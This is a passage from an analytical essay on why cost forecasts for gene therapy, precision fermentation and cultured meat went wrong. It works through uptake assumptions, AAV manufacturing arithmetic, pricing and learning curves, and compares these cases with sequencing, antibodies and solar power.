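The forecast number of patients depends mostly on assumed uptake. For rare diseases, Wong and colleagues assumed that a quarter of existing patients would seek treatment in the first year and that, after a six-month build-up, 40% of those patients would receive it. Under these assumptions, about 15% of existing patients would be treated over two years.

Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, provides a test of the model. The FDA approved two gene therapies for it, Casgevy and Lyfgenia, in December 2023. About 100,000 Americans have the disease, and *High-Stakes Medicine*, from the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, uses the standard assumption that a fifth of them have it severely enough to qualify. At the model's rates, about 3,000 of those 20,000 people would have been treated within two years.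 The center, writing about two years after the approvals, puts the actual number at fewer than 200.

Wong and colleagues acknowledged that they had little information about uptake. They tested how their results changed if the share of patients treated was 20% higher or lower, but for sickle cell disease the error was about fifteenfold. They also called their estimate conservative. It was conservative about the number of products, since it left out therapies that entered trials later, but not about the number of people who would receive them.

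This is the error of *assumed demand*, which means assuming the number of buyers, or the hours of use, that a figure depends on. It is easy to make in medicine because the number of people with a disease is well documented and can be mistaken for the number of customers. Other forecasts differed even on the number of patients. Wong and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast of over 340,000 US patients by 2030 for gene and stem cell therapies together, while BioPharm International reported another forecast of about 50,000.

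### What a dose costs to make

Most virus-based therapies use adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that causes no known disease. In the commonest process, workers grow human cells in a tank and add rings of DNA that carry the therapeutic gene and the instructions for building the virus. The cells make the particles, and workers then purify them, fill vials and test the batch. Manufacturers measure the product in vector genomes, the number of particles that carry the gene. Four numbers decide how many patients a batch can treat:

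> doses per batch = tank volume × yield per millilitre × share left after losses ÷ vector genomes per dose

Park, Matuszek and colleagues (2026) give figures for each in *rAAV production cost analysis*. They work for Thermo Fisher, which makes rAAV vectors for other companies, so they have access to real process data and an interest in showing that costs can fall.

Yield varies most. Their basic process gives 60 billion vector genomes per millilitre, and an improved one gives 880 billion.

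Only 23% of the vector survives purification, and the calculated number of patients per batch implies that about 18% reaches patients, presumably because filling and testing use up some more. Part of the loss comes from removing the empty shells that cells make alongside the full ones. These shells lack the gene and can be 50% to 90% of all particles, according to the review *Adeno-Associated Virus Vectors*. For one vector, Park and colleagues compared a removal step that raised the share of full shells 1.6-fold with one that raised it 1.84-fold. The stricter step cut recovery from 94% to 16% and raised the cost of each usable particle about sixfold.

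Dose size depends on where the virus has to go. The eye is small and enclosed, so a dose for inherited blindness takes 0.15 trillion vector genomes. Reaching muscles throughout the body takes about 91 trillion per kilogram of body weight. For a 31-kilogram child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, that is 2,800 trillion, nearly 19,000 times the eye dose.

Testing a batch costs about the same whatever its size. The shares that Park and colleagues give imply that test materials cost about $120,000 for a 50-litre batch and $110,000 for a 2,000-litre one. A small batch contains far fewer particles, so testing costs more per particle.

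The table follows two batches through the formula. The batch costs come from multiplying the study's cost per dose by its doses per batch.

| | 50 litres, basic process | 2,000 litres, improved process |
|---|---|---|
| Vector genomes in the tank | 3,000 trillion | 1.76 million trillion |
| Left for patients (about 18%) | 550 trillion | 324,000 trillion |
| Cost of the batch | $1.1 million | $4.9 million |
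| Eye doses in the batch | 3,700 | 2.2 million |
| Cost per eye dose if patients use them all | $302 | $2 |
| Cost per eye dose if 530 patients use them | $2,100 | $9,200 |
| Whole-body Duchenne doses in the batch | 0.2 | 116 |
| Cost per whole-body dose | $5.6 million | $42,000 |

Park and colleagues' figures of $302 per dose for a small batch and $2 for the large tank hold only if every dose is used. They estimate that about 530 people a year worldwide would receive the therapy for this form of blindness. One small batch would supply them all, with most of it left over, at about $2,100 per dose used. The large tank, which looked 150 times cheaper, would be more than four times as expensive. Assuming too much demand inflated the spending forecast, and here it makes the unit cost look too low.

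For the whole-body dose, the large tank is the only sensible choice, because a child would need the output of five small batches. But the cost per dose still depends on demand. Park and colleagues assume that doctors treat all existing patients within ten years. Unlike meat or fuel, the therapy is needed only once, so demand then falls to newly diagnosed children. The tanks stand partly idle, and the cost per dose rises.

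All these figures describe a process without failed batches, and the study excludes the costs of research and clinical trials. A company that lost one batch in five would pay 25% more for each usable dose.

### Cells from one patient

None of these savings applies to therapies that use the patient's own cells. Each batch treats one person, so a larger tank doesn't help, and workers must handle and test every batch separately. *A roadmap for affordable genetic medicines* (Kliegman, Zaghlula and colleagues, 2024) reports published unit costs of $60,000 to $90,000 for a CAR-T dose. The paper was written for a task force convened by the Innovative Genomics Institute, a California academic centre that wants cheaper therapies.

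The fixed costs can be worse. Moving one such therapy for an immune deficiency from an academic laboratory to commercial-grade production would cost an estimated $30 million to $40 million. The United States and Canada have only about ten new cases of the disease a year. Spread across every new patient over ten years, the transfer cost alone would add $300,000 to $400,000 per patient, before interest.

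Automated machines in hospitals could cut labour and clean-room costs. Kliegman and colleagues cite a Canadian public programme that makes CAR-T cells at a tenth of the cost of the commercial option, but this may compare the programme's cost with a company's price. The median US list price for cancer gene therapies, most of which are CAR-T, is about $510,000. A tenth of that is $51,000, not far below the published unit cost. If the "commercial option" means the price that hospitals pay, most of the tenfold saving comes from leaving out the company's margin, and only a little from cheaper manufacture.

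### The $10,000 dose

*Gene therapy*, an article by the contract research company Parexel, argues that manufacturing cost is a tiny part of the price. In its example, a 200-litre batch of AAV costs $2 million and yields 200 doses for whole-body treatment, or $10,000 a dose. That is 0.235% of a $4.25 million price.

The $4.25 million US price is for Lenmeldy, a different product made from each patient's own cells, so we can't use AAV production in tanks to estimate what it costs to make.

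The estimate of 200 doses per batch is also far too high. Park and colleagues use a middle yield of 500 billion vector genomes per millilitre for their standard cost estimates. At that yield, and with 18% left after losses, a 200-litre batch provides about 18,400 trillion vector genomes. At a dose of 91 trillion per kilogram of body weight, that is enough for about 200 kilograms of patients, or six or seven children. Each dose would cost around $300,000, thirty times Parexel's figure.

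Parexel's conclusion holds in a weaker form. Even a manufacturing cost of $300,000 would be only 13% of the median launch price of a single-use gene therapy, which Pelc and colleagues put at about $2.3 million. Manufacturing is therefore a minor part of the price for most products, but it isn't negligible for high whole-body doses.

The median can mislead, because few therapies cost close to it. Of the 26 products with a list price, 12 cost under $1 million, nine cost more than $3 million, and five fall in between. The cheaper group is mostly cancer therapies, and the more expensive group is mostly treatments for rare inherited diseases. The latest price is also in the more expensive group. Fayuvi, which the FDA approved in September 2026 for a fatal childhood brain disease, costs $3.9 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Ultragenyx gets FDA nod for first Sanfilippo A gene therapy* (2026).

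### What sets the price

*Improving process efficiency to reduce cost-of-goods per dose* (Thakur, Mink and colleagues, 2024) attributes the high cost of gene therapies, which are priced at up to $3.5 million, to low yields, purification losses and expensive materials. According to the paper, cutting costs by a factor of two or three would bring gene therapy into line with antibody drugs, which cost $0.3 million to $1.5 million over 30 years. That works if the whole price falls by two thirds, from $3.5 million to about $1.2 million. But the process improvements the paper discusses apply only to the manufacturing cost, not the whole price. If a dose costs $300,000 to make, cutting that by two thirds saves $200,000, and the price falls only to $3.3 million even if the company passes on all the savings.

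The error of *cost taken for price* is inferring what buyers will pay from production cost, or the reverse. A dose priced at $3.5 million may cost little to make. Roctavian, a therapy for the bleeding disorder haemophilia A, has a list price of $2.9 million in the United States and $1.5 million in Germany, though the product is the same. Park and colleagues calculate that a haemophilia A dose from a 2,000-litre tank costs $63,000 to make with their improved process and $689,000 with the basic one. Roctavian's maker uses a different method, based on insect cells, so these figures are only a rough guide, but no single cost in that range could explain both prices.

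Companies usually justify their prices by value. Health economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The price is then

> price = QALYs gained × price per QALY

Wong and colleagues estimated that Zolgensma, a therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy, adds 20.56 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They multiplied this by $101,663 per QALY to get $2.09 million, close to the actual price of $2.1 million. But they chose the price per QALY to fit Zolgensma and one other drug, so the match is weaker evidence for their formula than it would otherwise be. Kliegman and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't include manufacturing cost, so a cheaper process wouldn't change the estimated price.

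Companies also sometimes charge more than a therapy's estimated value. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a non-profit that assesses drug prices, valued the two sickle cell therapies at up to $1.91 million each. Lyfgenia, one of the two, is priced at about $3 million.

Development cost and small populations explain why companies ask for so much. Kliegman and colleagues modelled the price a non-profit would need in order to recover $1 billion of development cost, including failed projects, within seven years. The number of patients matters more than anything else in their model:

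| Patients a year | Price needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | $1.68 million |
| 2,000 | about $276,000 |
| 10,000 | $132,699 |

The figures roughly fit the plant formula, with about $100,000 per patient plus about $316 million a year split among all patients. By comparison, building the factory for $861 million instead of $4 million raises the price only from $241,064 to $317,270.

Development cost determines the price a company needs, while the treatment's value to the patient and the insurer's budget limit the price it can get. Spending more on research doesn't make an insurer pay more. When the price a company can get, multiplied by the number of patients it can reach, falls short of the revenue it needs, the company withdraws the product or fails.

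### Why sales fell short

US insurers pay for a cure on the day of treatment, but the savings come over decades. Workers under 45 typically stay in a job for three to five years, and many change insurer when they leave. The Schaeffer Center's figures for sickle cell disease, $1.7 million in lifetime medical costs and a median age at death of 43, work out to roughly $40,000 a year. An insurer that pays $3 million for Lyfgenia and loses the patient after four years has saved about $160,000. Later savings go to the patient's next insurer or the state.

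Hospitals can lose money too. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, often pays a fixed sum for a hospital stay, which may be well under $1 million for a therapy that lists at $2.8 million. Starting a cell therapy programme also costs a hospital more than $1 million before it treats anyone.

State budgets also limit how many people can be treated. The Schaeffer Center calculates that treating 116 people with Lyfgenia, a tenth of those eligible in Maryland, would use about 6% of the state's share of funding for Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes.

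Three cases show the effect on revenue. The patient numbers for Roctavian and bluebird bio are estimates, which divide sales by list prices.

| Therapy | Price | Sales and patients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glybera (uniQure), for a rare fat-processing disorder | About €1 million | One paying patient | The European licence lapsed in 2017 |
| Roctavian (BioMarin), for haemophilia A | $2.9 million in the US, $1.5 million in Germany | About $3.5 million in 2023 and $26 million in 2024, or 9 to 17 patients that year | BioMarin decided in 2025 to sell it |
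| Three therapies from bluebird bio, for two blood diseases and a brain disease | $2.8 million to $3.1 million | About $30 million in 2023 and $84 million in 2024, or about 28 patients that year | Private investors bought the company in 2025 |

In 2012, Glybera became the first gene therapy approved in Europe. It would have failed commercially however little it cost to make. Few insurers were willing to pay for it, because perhaps one or two people in a million have the disease it treats and the evidence of benefit was thin.

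Haemophilia A is common by comparison, and BioMarin expected $100 million to $200 million in Roctavian sales in 2023. Actual sales were about a thirtieth of the lower figure. Price was only part of the reason. Patients already had effective drugs, levels of the clotting protein that the therapy supplies fell over the years in trials, and many patients needed steroids to control their immune response. A forecast based only on the number of people with haemophilia would have missed these problems. At 15 patients a year, the shared costs in Kliegman's model would exceed $20 million a patient, more than any insurer would pay.

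bluebird's therapies worked well, and demand still came slowly. The company had left Europe in 2021 after failing to agree on prices with insurers there. In the United States, it won approvals in 2022 and 2023, but each patient had to find a qualified hospital, secure approval from an insurer and go through months of cell collection and manufacture. The company had been worth more than $10 billion in 2018, and the buyers paid less than $50 million up front. Its final year of sales was nearly three times the previous one, so some of the patients may have been late and not missing. A company with large fixed costs and little cash can't wait to find out.

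### How costs could still fall

Kohn, Chen and Spencer (2023), in *Successes and challenges in clinical gene therapy*, called the costs of AAV therapies "astronomical" but expected them to decline as processes improved. In one such improvement, Park and colleagues raised the yield almost fifteenfold by adjusting the amount and mix of DNA and the density of the cells. The modelled cost of a whole-body dose made in a 2,000-litre tank fell from $458,000 to $42,000.

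A higher yield doesn't always mean a lower cost. Running the tank in perfusion gave 940 billion vector genomes per millilitre instead of 880 billion. But its materials cost over five times as much as those for the basic process, and a dose cost $82,000. Reusing the expensive resin that captures the virus saved only 3% to 4% of material costs.

Much of the fall from $458,000 comes from starting with a poor process. At the study's middle yield of 500 billion, the same dose already costs $86,000, so a company at that yield can expect to halve its cost rather than cut it by 90%. On a therapy priced at $3 million, halving the cost would save about 1.5% of the price.

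Cutting the shared costs would matter more, and gene editing offers a way to do it. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. A team led by Kiran Musunuru and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas had designed a treatment for his mutation in about six months. It used tiny fat droplets instead of a virus to carry the instructions for an editing enzyme and a short strand of RNA that guides the enzyme to the mutation. For a patient with another mutation, the team could keep the droplets and the enzyme and change only the guide RNA.

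Whether this saves money depends largely on the regulator. Under the FDA's older approach, each new guide counted as a new product and needed its own development programme. Parexel describes a hypothetical from Peter Marks, then head of the FDA division for these therapies, about a disease with 30 mutations. If a company proved its editor could correct several types of mutation, the FDA might approve it for all 30.

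The FDA has since moved in that direction. In January 2026 it loosened some manufacturing requirements for cell and gene therapies (Goodwin, *Reforms to FDA Requirements for Cell and Gene Therapy Products*). In October it published guidance on "plug and play" gene therapies, which offers a route to approval for treatments that help different groups of patients with the same disease (Jensen 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, also committed up to $160 million to scalable gene editing for rare diseases (Pinchbeck 2026, *Industry Insights*).

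In Kliegman's model, treatments for ten diseases with 200 patients a year each would each need a price of $1.68 million if developed separately. If one development programme could serve all ten, the price needed would be about $276,000, close to $250,000, the most US insurers will pay without extra scrutiny. But the FDA does not consider price when it approves a drug, so a company that sets its price by the treatment's value could keep the whole saving.

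## Ask whether costs will fall with experience

Most of the forecasts for cultured meat, cellulosic ethanol and gene therapy were too optimistic, and a reader who studies only cases like these will expect every forecast to be. But some costs have fallen as fast as anyone promised, or faster. Backers of new technologies often cite DNA sequencing, antibody drugs and solar power, which all became far cheaper to produce. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how costs fall and for which products.

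### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Analysts have since fitted the same pattern, called Wright's law or the learning curve, to many other products:

> cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^−b

Cumulative output is everything made so far, counted in multiples of the first unit or batch. The exponent b sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^−b, so the learning rate, the fraction of the cost saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^−b. A 20% learning rate means b is about 0.322.

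For the cost to fall a hundredfold at that rate, 0.8 multiplied by itself d times must equal 0.01. That gives d = 20.6 doublings, and 2^20.6 is about 1.6 million. The industry must therefore make 1.6 million times its starting output. The answer changes enormously with the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Output needed for a tenfold fall | Output needed for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 million times the start | 14 trillion times |
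| 20% | 1,300 times | 1.6 million times |
| 30% | 88 times | 7,700 times |
| 40% | 23 times | 520 times |

If output grows by a steady percentage each year, cost falls by a steady percentage too. Solar generation grew by 44% a year for 30 years, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). At that pace output doubles every 1.9 years, and a 20% learning rate cuts costs by about 11% a year, close to solar's average of about 10% over several decades.

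That is why it's hard to tell Wright's law from a plain time trend, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage a year regardless of how much is produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on historical data and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction. They differ once output growth slows, because under Wright's law costs then fall more slowly. A forecast based on Wright's law therefore depends on finding buyers for the extra output, and a forecaster who doesn't say who they are has made the *assumed demand* error.

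It's also unclear whether experience causes costs to fall. Making more of a product may teach a company to make it more cheaply, but a product that gets cheaper for other reasons also sells more, and both produce the same curve. Way and colleagues say that experience doesn't directly lower costs but accompanies things that do, such as research spending. So a government that pays for ten doublings of cumulative production can't count on ten rounds of savings.

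Still, the method has a good record on technologies that are already improving. Researchers tested a version that includes error margins on 50 technologies, making roughly 6,000 forecasts from past data alone, up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. But Way and colleagues note that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies and have risen for some, such as nuclear power. Someone with a new process doesn't yet know whether its costs will fall.

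### Forecasts that were met or beaten

In February 2004 the US National Institutes of Health asked researchers for cheaper ways to read DNA. At the time, sequencing a mammal-sized genome cost $10 million to $50 million. NIH wanted to cut this by a factor of at least 100, perhaps within five years, and by a factor of 10,000 in about ten years. Anderson reported in *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* that the ultimate goal was a $1,000 genome. That October NHGRI (2004), the NIH institute for genome research, announced more than $38 million in grants and set a near-term target of $100,000.

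These were bold goals. If the cost had halved every two years, roughly as the cost of computing did, it would have fallen from $10 million to only about $310,000 in a decade. The actual cost fell below $100,000 in 2009, and Technology Networks later reported a cost below $40,000. In January 2014, a month before the ten years were up, the machine maker Illumina (2014) announced the first $1,000 genome.

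Illumina's figure depended on how heavily a laboratory used the machines. Bio-IT World's *What You Need to Know About Illumina's New Sequencers* (2014) put the materials for a full run at $12,750, or just under $800 for each of 16 genomes. The standard order was ten machines, at about $1 million each. Spread over three years, that is $3.3 million a year, or $185 a genome for a laboratory that sequences 18,000 a year, about the system's full load, and $1,100 a genome for one that sequences 3,000.

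NHGRI tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funded. According to its *Cost Categories*, these figures include labour, materials, overheads and machines but not later data analysis. By this measure, a genome cost about $4,000 in early 2014 and did not fall below $1,000 until 2019. So Illumina met the $1,000 goal on time by its own count, but the centres met it about five years late. Even by the centres' figures, the forecast was far closer than any on record for cultured meat.

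Sequencing costs fell partly because the product became easier to make. In its cost series, NHGRI has assumed since January 2008 that laboratories compare each new genome with a finished human one, which takes less work than assembling a genome from scratch. But costs kept falling for years afterward. *Average cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001-2022 (USD Millions)* (HolonIQ, 2023) gives NHGRI's figure for 2022 as $525. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced equipment for a "$60 genome", while Human Longevity (2026) was selling clinical-grade sequencing to consumers for $599. The $60 is a machine maker's claim and the $599 is a retail price, so the difference between them doesn't measure anyone's profit.

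Antibody drugs are a closer comparison for cultured meat, because companies also make them with animal cells in large tanks. Early processes yielded a few tenths of a gram per litre or less, and by the late 2000s good ones yielded about 5 grams. Brian Kelley, an engineer at Genentech, estimated in *Industrialization of mAb production technology* (2009) that a plant making ten tonnes a year could produce purified antibody for a few tens of dollars a gram. At the early yields, a gram had cost hundreds of dollars or more. Most of the saving came from cells that secrete more protein, which spreads the cost of each tank over more grams. This shows that the costs of biological production can fall a long way, but not that anyone predicted the fall well, because no well-known forecast had set a date for it.

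It is also limited reassurance for anyone planning to sell food, because a few tens of dollars a gram is tens of thousands of dollars a kilogram, about a thousand times what cells can cost as food.

Solar power beat its forecasts by the widest margin. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year, which cuts a cost by 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Many models also set a floor below which the cost could never go, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

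Experts asked for their own estimates did no better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Costs fell more than the experts had expected. Learning curves and time trends fitted to past data came closer, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, but they too underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the middle forecast was above the actual cost, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The researchers warn that six related technologies over ten years are a small sample, and that the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

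Experts were too cautious about solar costs, while founders were too hopeful about the cost of cultivated meat. This may be because people in a field favour forecasts that seem respectable given its recent past. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years.

### An extrapolation that missed

In 2019 the think tank RethinkX published *Rethinking Food and Agriculture 2020–2030*, by Catherine Tubb and Tony Seba. It covered precision fermentation, in which microbes with an added gene make a chosen protein, such as the whey protein in milk, in tanks. They wrote that the cost had fallen from $1 million a kilogram in 2000 to about $100, and would be below $10 by 2023–25. They also forecast that the number of cows in the United States would fall by half by 2030, leaving the cattle industry all but bankrupt.

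A fall from $1 million to $100 a kilogram in 19 years averages 38% a year. At that rate, the cost would reach $10 in under five years, in late 2023, so the near-term forecast is almost exactly an extension of the past trend. If the trend continued to 2030, a kilogram would cost about 48 cents. But microbes need sugar, and if a kilogram of protein takes five kilograms of sugar at 50 cents each, the sugar alone costs $2.50. In that case, the decline must slow well before 2030.

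The starting point of $1 million a kilogram is doubtful too. In 2000, makers of washing-powder enzymes were already growing microbial protein in bulk for far less, since nobody could have afforded the washing powder otherwise. Costs that high apply to drugs and research proteins, which are made in tiny lots to high purity. Much of the apparent fall in cost comes from switching from those products to a food ingredient.

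Producers don't publish their unit costs, so outsiders can't say exactly how far the $10 forecast missed, but the market gives a fair indication. Whey protein isolate from cows sold for well over $10 a kilogram in 2025, as demand for protein pushed up prices. A company that could make the same protein for less than $10 would have had every reason to expand, and food manufacturers to switch to it. Yet microbial whey and egg proteins remain niche ingredients.

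Production volumes are tiny compared with the forecast. Liberation Labs, a US company, broke ground in 2023 on a plant in Indiana with 600,000 litres of tanks, which is large for this industry. If each litre yielded 1.5 kilograms of protein a year, the plant would make 900 tonnes. American cows produce roughly 3.3 million tonnes of milk protein a year, so replacing half of it would take more than 1,800 such plants.

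The US cattle herd did shrink, from about 95 million at the start of 2019 to about 86 million at the start of 2026. Drought and expensive feed explain most of that, and beef prices reached records, when a loss of customers would have pushed them down. For the cattle forecast to come true by 2030, the herd would have to lose another 39 million animals in four years.

### Starting from a prototype

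The RethinkX curve is a mild case of the *prototype baseline* error, which means measuring progress from a hand-made prototype and extending that fall into the future. Mosa Meat's announced 100,000-fold cost cut since 2013 is an extreme case. At a 20% learning rate, a cut that large takes 51.6 doublings of cumulative production. Starting from one five-ounce patty, the industry would have had to make almost 900 years' worth of the world's meat and seafood. It made far less than that, so the fall can't have come from production experience, and a learning curve drawn through it is meaningless.

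Most of the fall in cost must have come from savings that a company can make only once. Making a prototype takes months of skilled handwork and ingredients bought in small bottles at research prices. Suppose the first kilogram costs $10,000, of which $9,900 is hand labour and research-grade supplies and $100 is feed, power and equipment that any factory would need. Eliminating the $9,900 cuts the cost a hundredfold, and a competent engineer may do it in a few years. A further tenfold cut would have to come from the remaining $100, by quite different means.

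Doublings also get harder as production grows. Going from one kilogram to about 1,000 kilograms takes ten doublings, as does going from 1,000 tonnes to a million, so the two stretches look equally long on a logarithmic chart. But a pilot laboratory can manage the first, while every doubling in the second needs new factories, lenders and customers.

The learning rate is hard to estimate from early data. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, reports that forecasts using the same rate can also differ a lot depending on how the analyst applies it. For example, a hypothetical product costs $100 a kilogram, of which $60 is a new process and $40 is a traded commodity such as sugar. After ten doublings of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate, an analyst who applies the rate to the whole cost gets $10.70. One who applies it only to the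 new process gets $46.40, and ten more doublings reduce that only to $40.70.

### What predicts steep learning

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, examined why costs fall faster with experience for some technologies than for others. They reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies by how complex their design is and how much each unit must be adapted to its site or user. Solar panels and LEDs are simple and standard, and are on track to meet climate targets, unlike nuclear plants, biomass power and carbon capture. According to IIT Delhi's summary, engineers can't easily simulate a very complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so refining it takes a long time.

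Size also affects how quickly costs fall with experience. Wilson (2023), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*, finds that small, cheap units that factories replicate spread faster than large, indivisible ones that engineers must scale up, and that the small units' costs fall faster with experience. A factory making a million panels has far more chances to find a fault than a builder of power stations, who may complete only ten.

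The typology could simply be a good description of results its authors already knew, but one test of it is encouraging. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) converts expert ratings of complexity and customisation into learning rates. For wind, solar panels and solar thermal plants, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. However, wide ranges overlap easily, and the test covered only three technologies.

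In biotechnology, how far costs fall with experience also depends on whether the product is information or bulk matter. A sequencing machine reads DNA in tiny spots on a chip, and engineers can make the spots smaller, so the same chemicals read more genomes. Customers want only the data, so the sample size doesn't matter to them. AI output is also information, and its price per token, the word fragment that developers charge for, has dropped quickly. Meat producers can't shrink their product this way, because customers are buying the material itself. Yaman, in *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?*, makes the same distinction between ingredients of the growth medium. Growth factors carry a signal, so a company can breed cells that need less of them, but amino acids become part of the meat, and cells can't do without them.

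The other is how close input prices already are to commodity prices. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces US coal power from 1882 to 2006. The first plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency grew more than tenfold over 80 years, which lowered the fuel cost per unit of power, and then stayed at 32% to 34%. After that, the fuel cost depended on the price of coal, which had fluctuated without a trend for over a century. Construction costs fell until 1970 and then rose for 20 years, partly because of pollution controls. The paper concludes that the price of coal sets a fluctuating floor on the cost of coal power. The same applies to a process that converts sugar or soy into another product, with yield in place of efficiency.

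The table places the biotechnologies on this scale. Malhotra and Schmidt rated only energy technologies, so the placings here are judgements.

| Technology | How standard the unit is | Main limit on learning | Learning to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Same machine and chip for every genome | Little, since the product is information | Steep, as observed |
| Antibody drugs | Similar tanks and purification for each drug | Yields per litre are already high | Steep at first, slower now |
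| Gene editing with a swappable guide | Standard, if regulators accept one platform | Number of patients | Possibly steep |
| Virus-based gene therapy | Each virus needs its own process | Too few doses to learn from | Large gains in yield, then slow |
| Cell therapy from one patient | One batch per person | Handling and testing by staff | Slow unless machines take over |
| Proteins from microbes | Standard tanks, a new strain for each protein | Sugar, tanks and purification | Slow for bulk food |
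| Cellulosic ethanol | Each plant depends on local stalks | Solids, construction cost, feedstock price | Slow |
| Cultured meat | No agreed tank design yet | Feed, and cells per litre of tank | Steep for growth factors, slower for the rest |

RAND's data on chemical plants support the low ratings for large process plants, since newer plants performed no better than older ones. HolonIQ rates gene therapy much higher and suggests that its cost could fall as the cost of sequencing did. But the same sequencing chip can read anyone's DNA, while each gene therapy needs its own manufacturing process and trials, and the prices insurers pay depend little on the cost of manufacture.

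### Cultured meat and solar

Yaman, who used to run operations at the cultured meat company Mission Barns, makes the best-known case that cultured meat resembles solar. Both need expensive factories and sell a commodity at thin margins against an established rival. Solar took decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, and many people wrote it off. BP left the business in 2011, saying it couldn't make money. Yaman wrote in March 2023 that cultured meat had received less than ten years of serious research and a few billion dollars, so judging it then was like judging solar in 1990. Solar makers first sold to customers who would pay high prices, such as satellite operators. He thinks blends of cells and plant protein can provide a similar early market for cultured meat.

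He also argues that cost models are better at showing that something can work than that it can't, because the modeller may not have thought of every route. That seems right, since Pasitka's team grew cells at a density above Humbird's supposed ceiling, much as solar costs fell below their supposed floors.

The comparison with solar power is weakest on feed. Sunlight is free, so nearly all of the cost of solar power is equipment, which factories can learn to make more cheaply. A meat company has to buy feed for every kilogram it makes. Purified amino acids may still resemble the silicon in solar panels, since their price falls as volume grows, but the soy or sugar they are made from is a commodity like coal, whose price doesn't fall in the same way.

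This floor is lower than critics sometimes suggest. A chicken eats about two kilograms of feed for each kilogram it weighs, and the feed is about 20% protein. Those 400 grams of protein produce edible meat containing about 130 grams. Cells that wasted no protein would need roughly a third as much, so feed alone doesn't rule out matching the price of chicken. But the tanks, power, filters and staff would still have to cost less than the feed and farming they replace. Yaman himself says that matching meat fully, at scale and at a competitive price, isn't feasible in the short term.

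Arthur D. Little forecasts that the cost of a finished product will fall from the low €40s a kilogram in 2026 to about €10 by the end of the decade. Under Wright's law, with a 20% learning rate, getting there from €42 would take roughly 6.4 doublings of cumulative output, or 86 times the output to date. If the industry had made 450 tonnes so far, one year of UPSIDE's claimed capacity, its total would have to reach about 39,000 tonnes by 2030. A better cell line or fewer cells in the recipe could reach €10 with less output, though a recipe with fewer cells is also a different product. Humbird's $37 is not a suitable starting point for this calculation because it already assumes cheap amino acids from a large supply industry, so the learning curve would count those savings twice.

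## Weigh the forecaster and the rival explanations

The errors described so far don't explain why so many capable people made them, and the explanation affects how to judge the next forecast. If animal cells can't be grown cheaply, more money won't rescue a late product, but it might if investors left a sound technology too early. If founders named early dates to attract funds, readers should discount founders' claims. And if journalists and investors picked out the boldest of many reasonable guesses, the field may be better at forecasting than its record suggests.

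### Four explanations

Paul Wood thinks the forecasters ignored limits that biology and engineering impose. He used to direct discovery research at Pfizer's animal health business, where he oversaw the production of vaccines in tanks of living cells. In The Counter's *Lab-grown meat is supposed to be inevitable* (2021), he said that cultured meat companies were promising to run an old process better than anyone ever had. Humbird, after more than two years on his cost model, described hitting a "Wall of No" made up of limits in cell metabolism, tank design, ingredient costs and construction. Some of these limits conflict. Fast-growing cells, for example, tend to produce more waste, which slows their growth. If Wood and Humbird are right, even companies with plenty of money and permission to sell should miss their targets.

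Friedrich argued in September 2026 that if cultured meat never matches the price of ordinary meat, the cause will be poor execution, not the science. He points to bans in several US states, the lack of approval in the European Union, approvals that came years after regulators had finished their reviews, and the difficulty of financing factories. These problems put off investors, so some companies failed and others cut research, which he calls a vicious cycle. As evidence that the science is sound, he says that the salmon company Wildtype spends less than $10 a pound on inputs. He also quotes Zak Weston of Food System Innovations, a group that supports alternatives to conventional meat, who reviewed cost models from five companies and concluded that their current cells and growth medium could match the cost of ordinary meat in commercial-scale plants. If Friedrich is right, technical results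 should keep improving while few plants get built, and companies with both money and approval should do much better than the rest.

Others think the forecasts were a way of raising money. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) distinguishes optimism bias, which is self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, which is lying by promoters who understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding. Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, expects honest optimism to explain more where pressure is low, and misrepresentation to explain more where rivals compete hard for money. Sociologists who study expectations, such as Harro van Lente, make the milder point that a promise recruits people whether or not its author believes it. A launch date attracts investors, staff and reporters, and once they have made plans around it, the company has to keep pursuing it. Fassler,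 in *The disingenuous hype around lab-grown meat has costs*, accuses cultured meat companies of making extravagant promises and then gradually pushing back their targets. If fundraising is the main cause of the optimistic forecasts, people who need money should forecast more boldly than people who don't.

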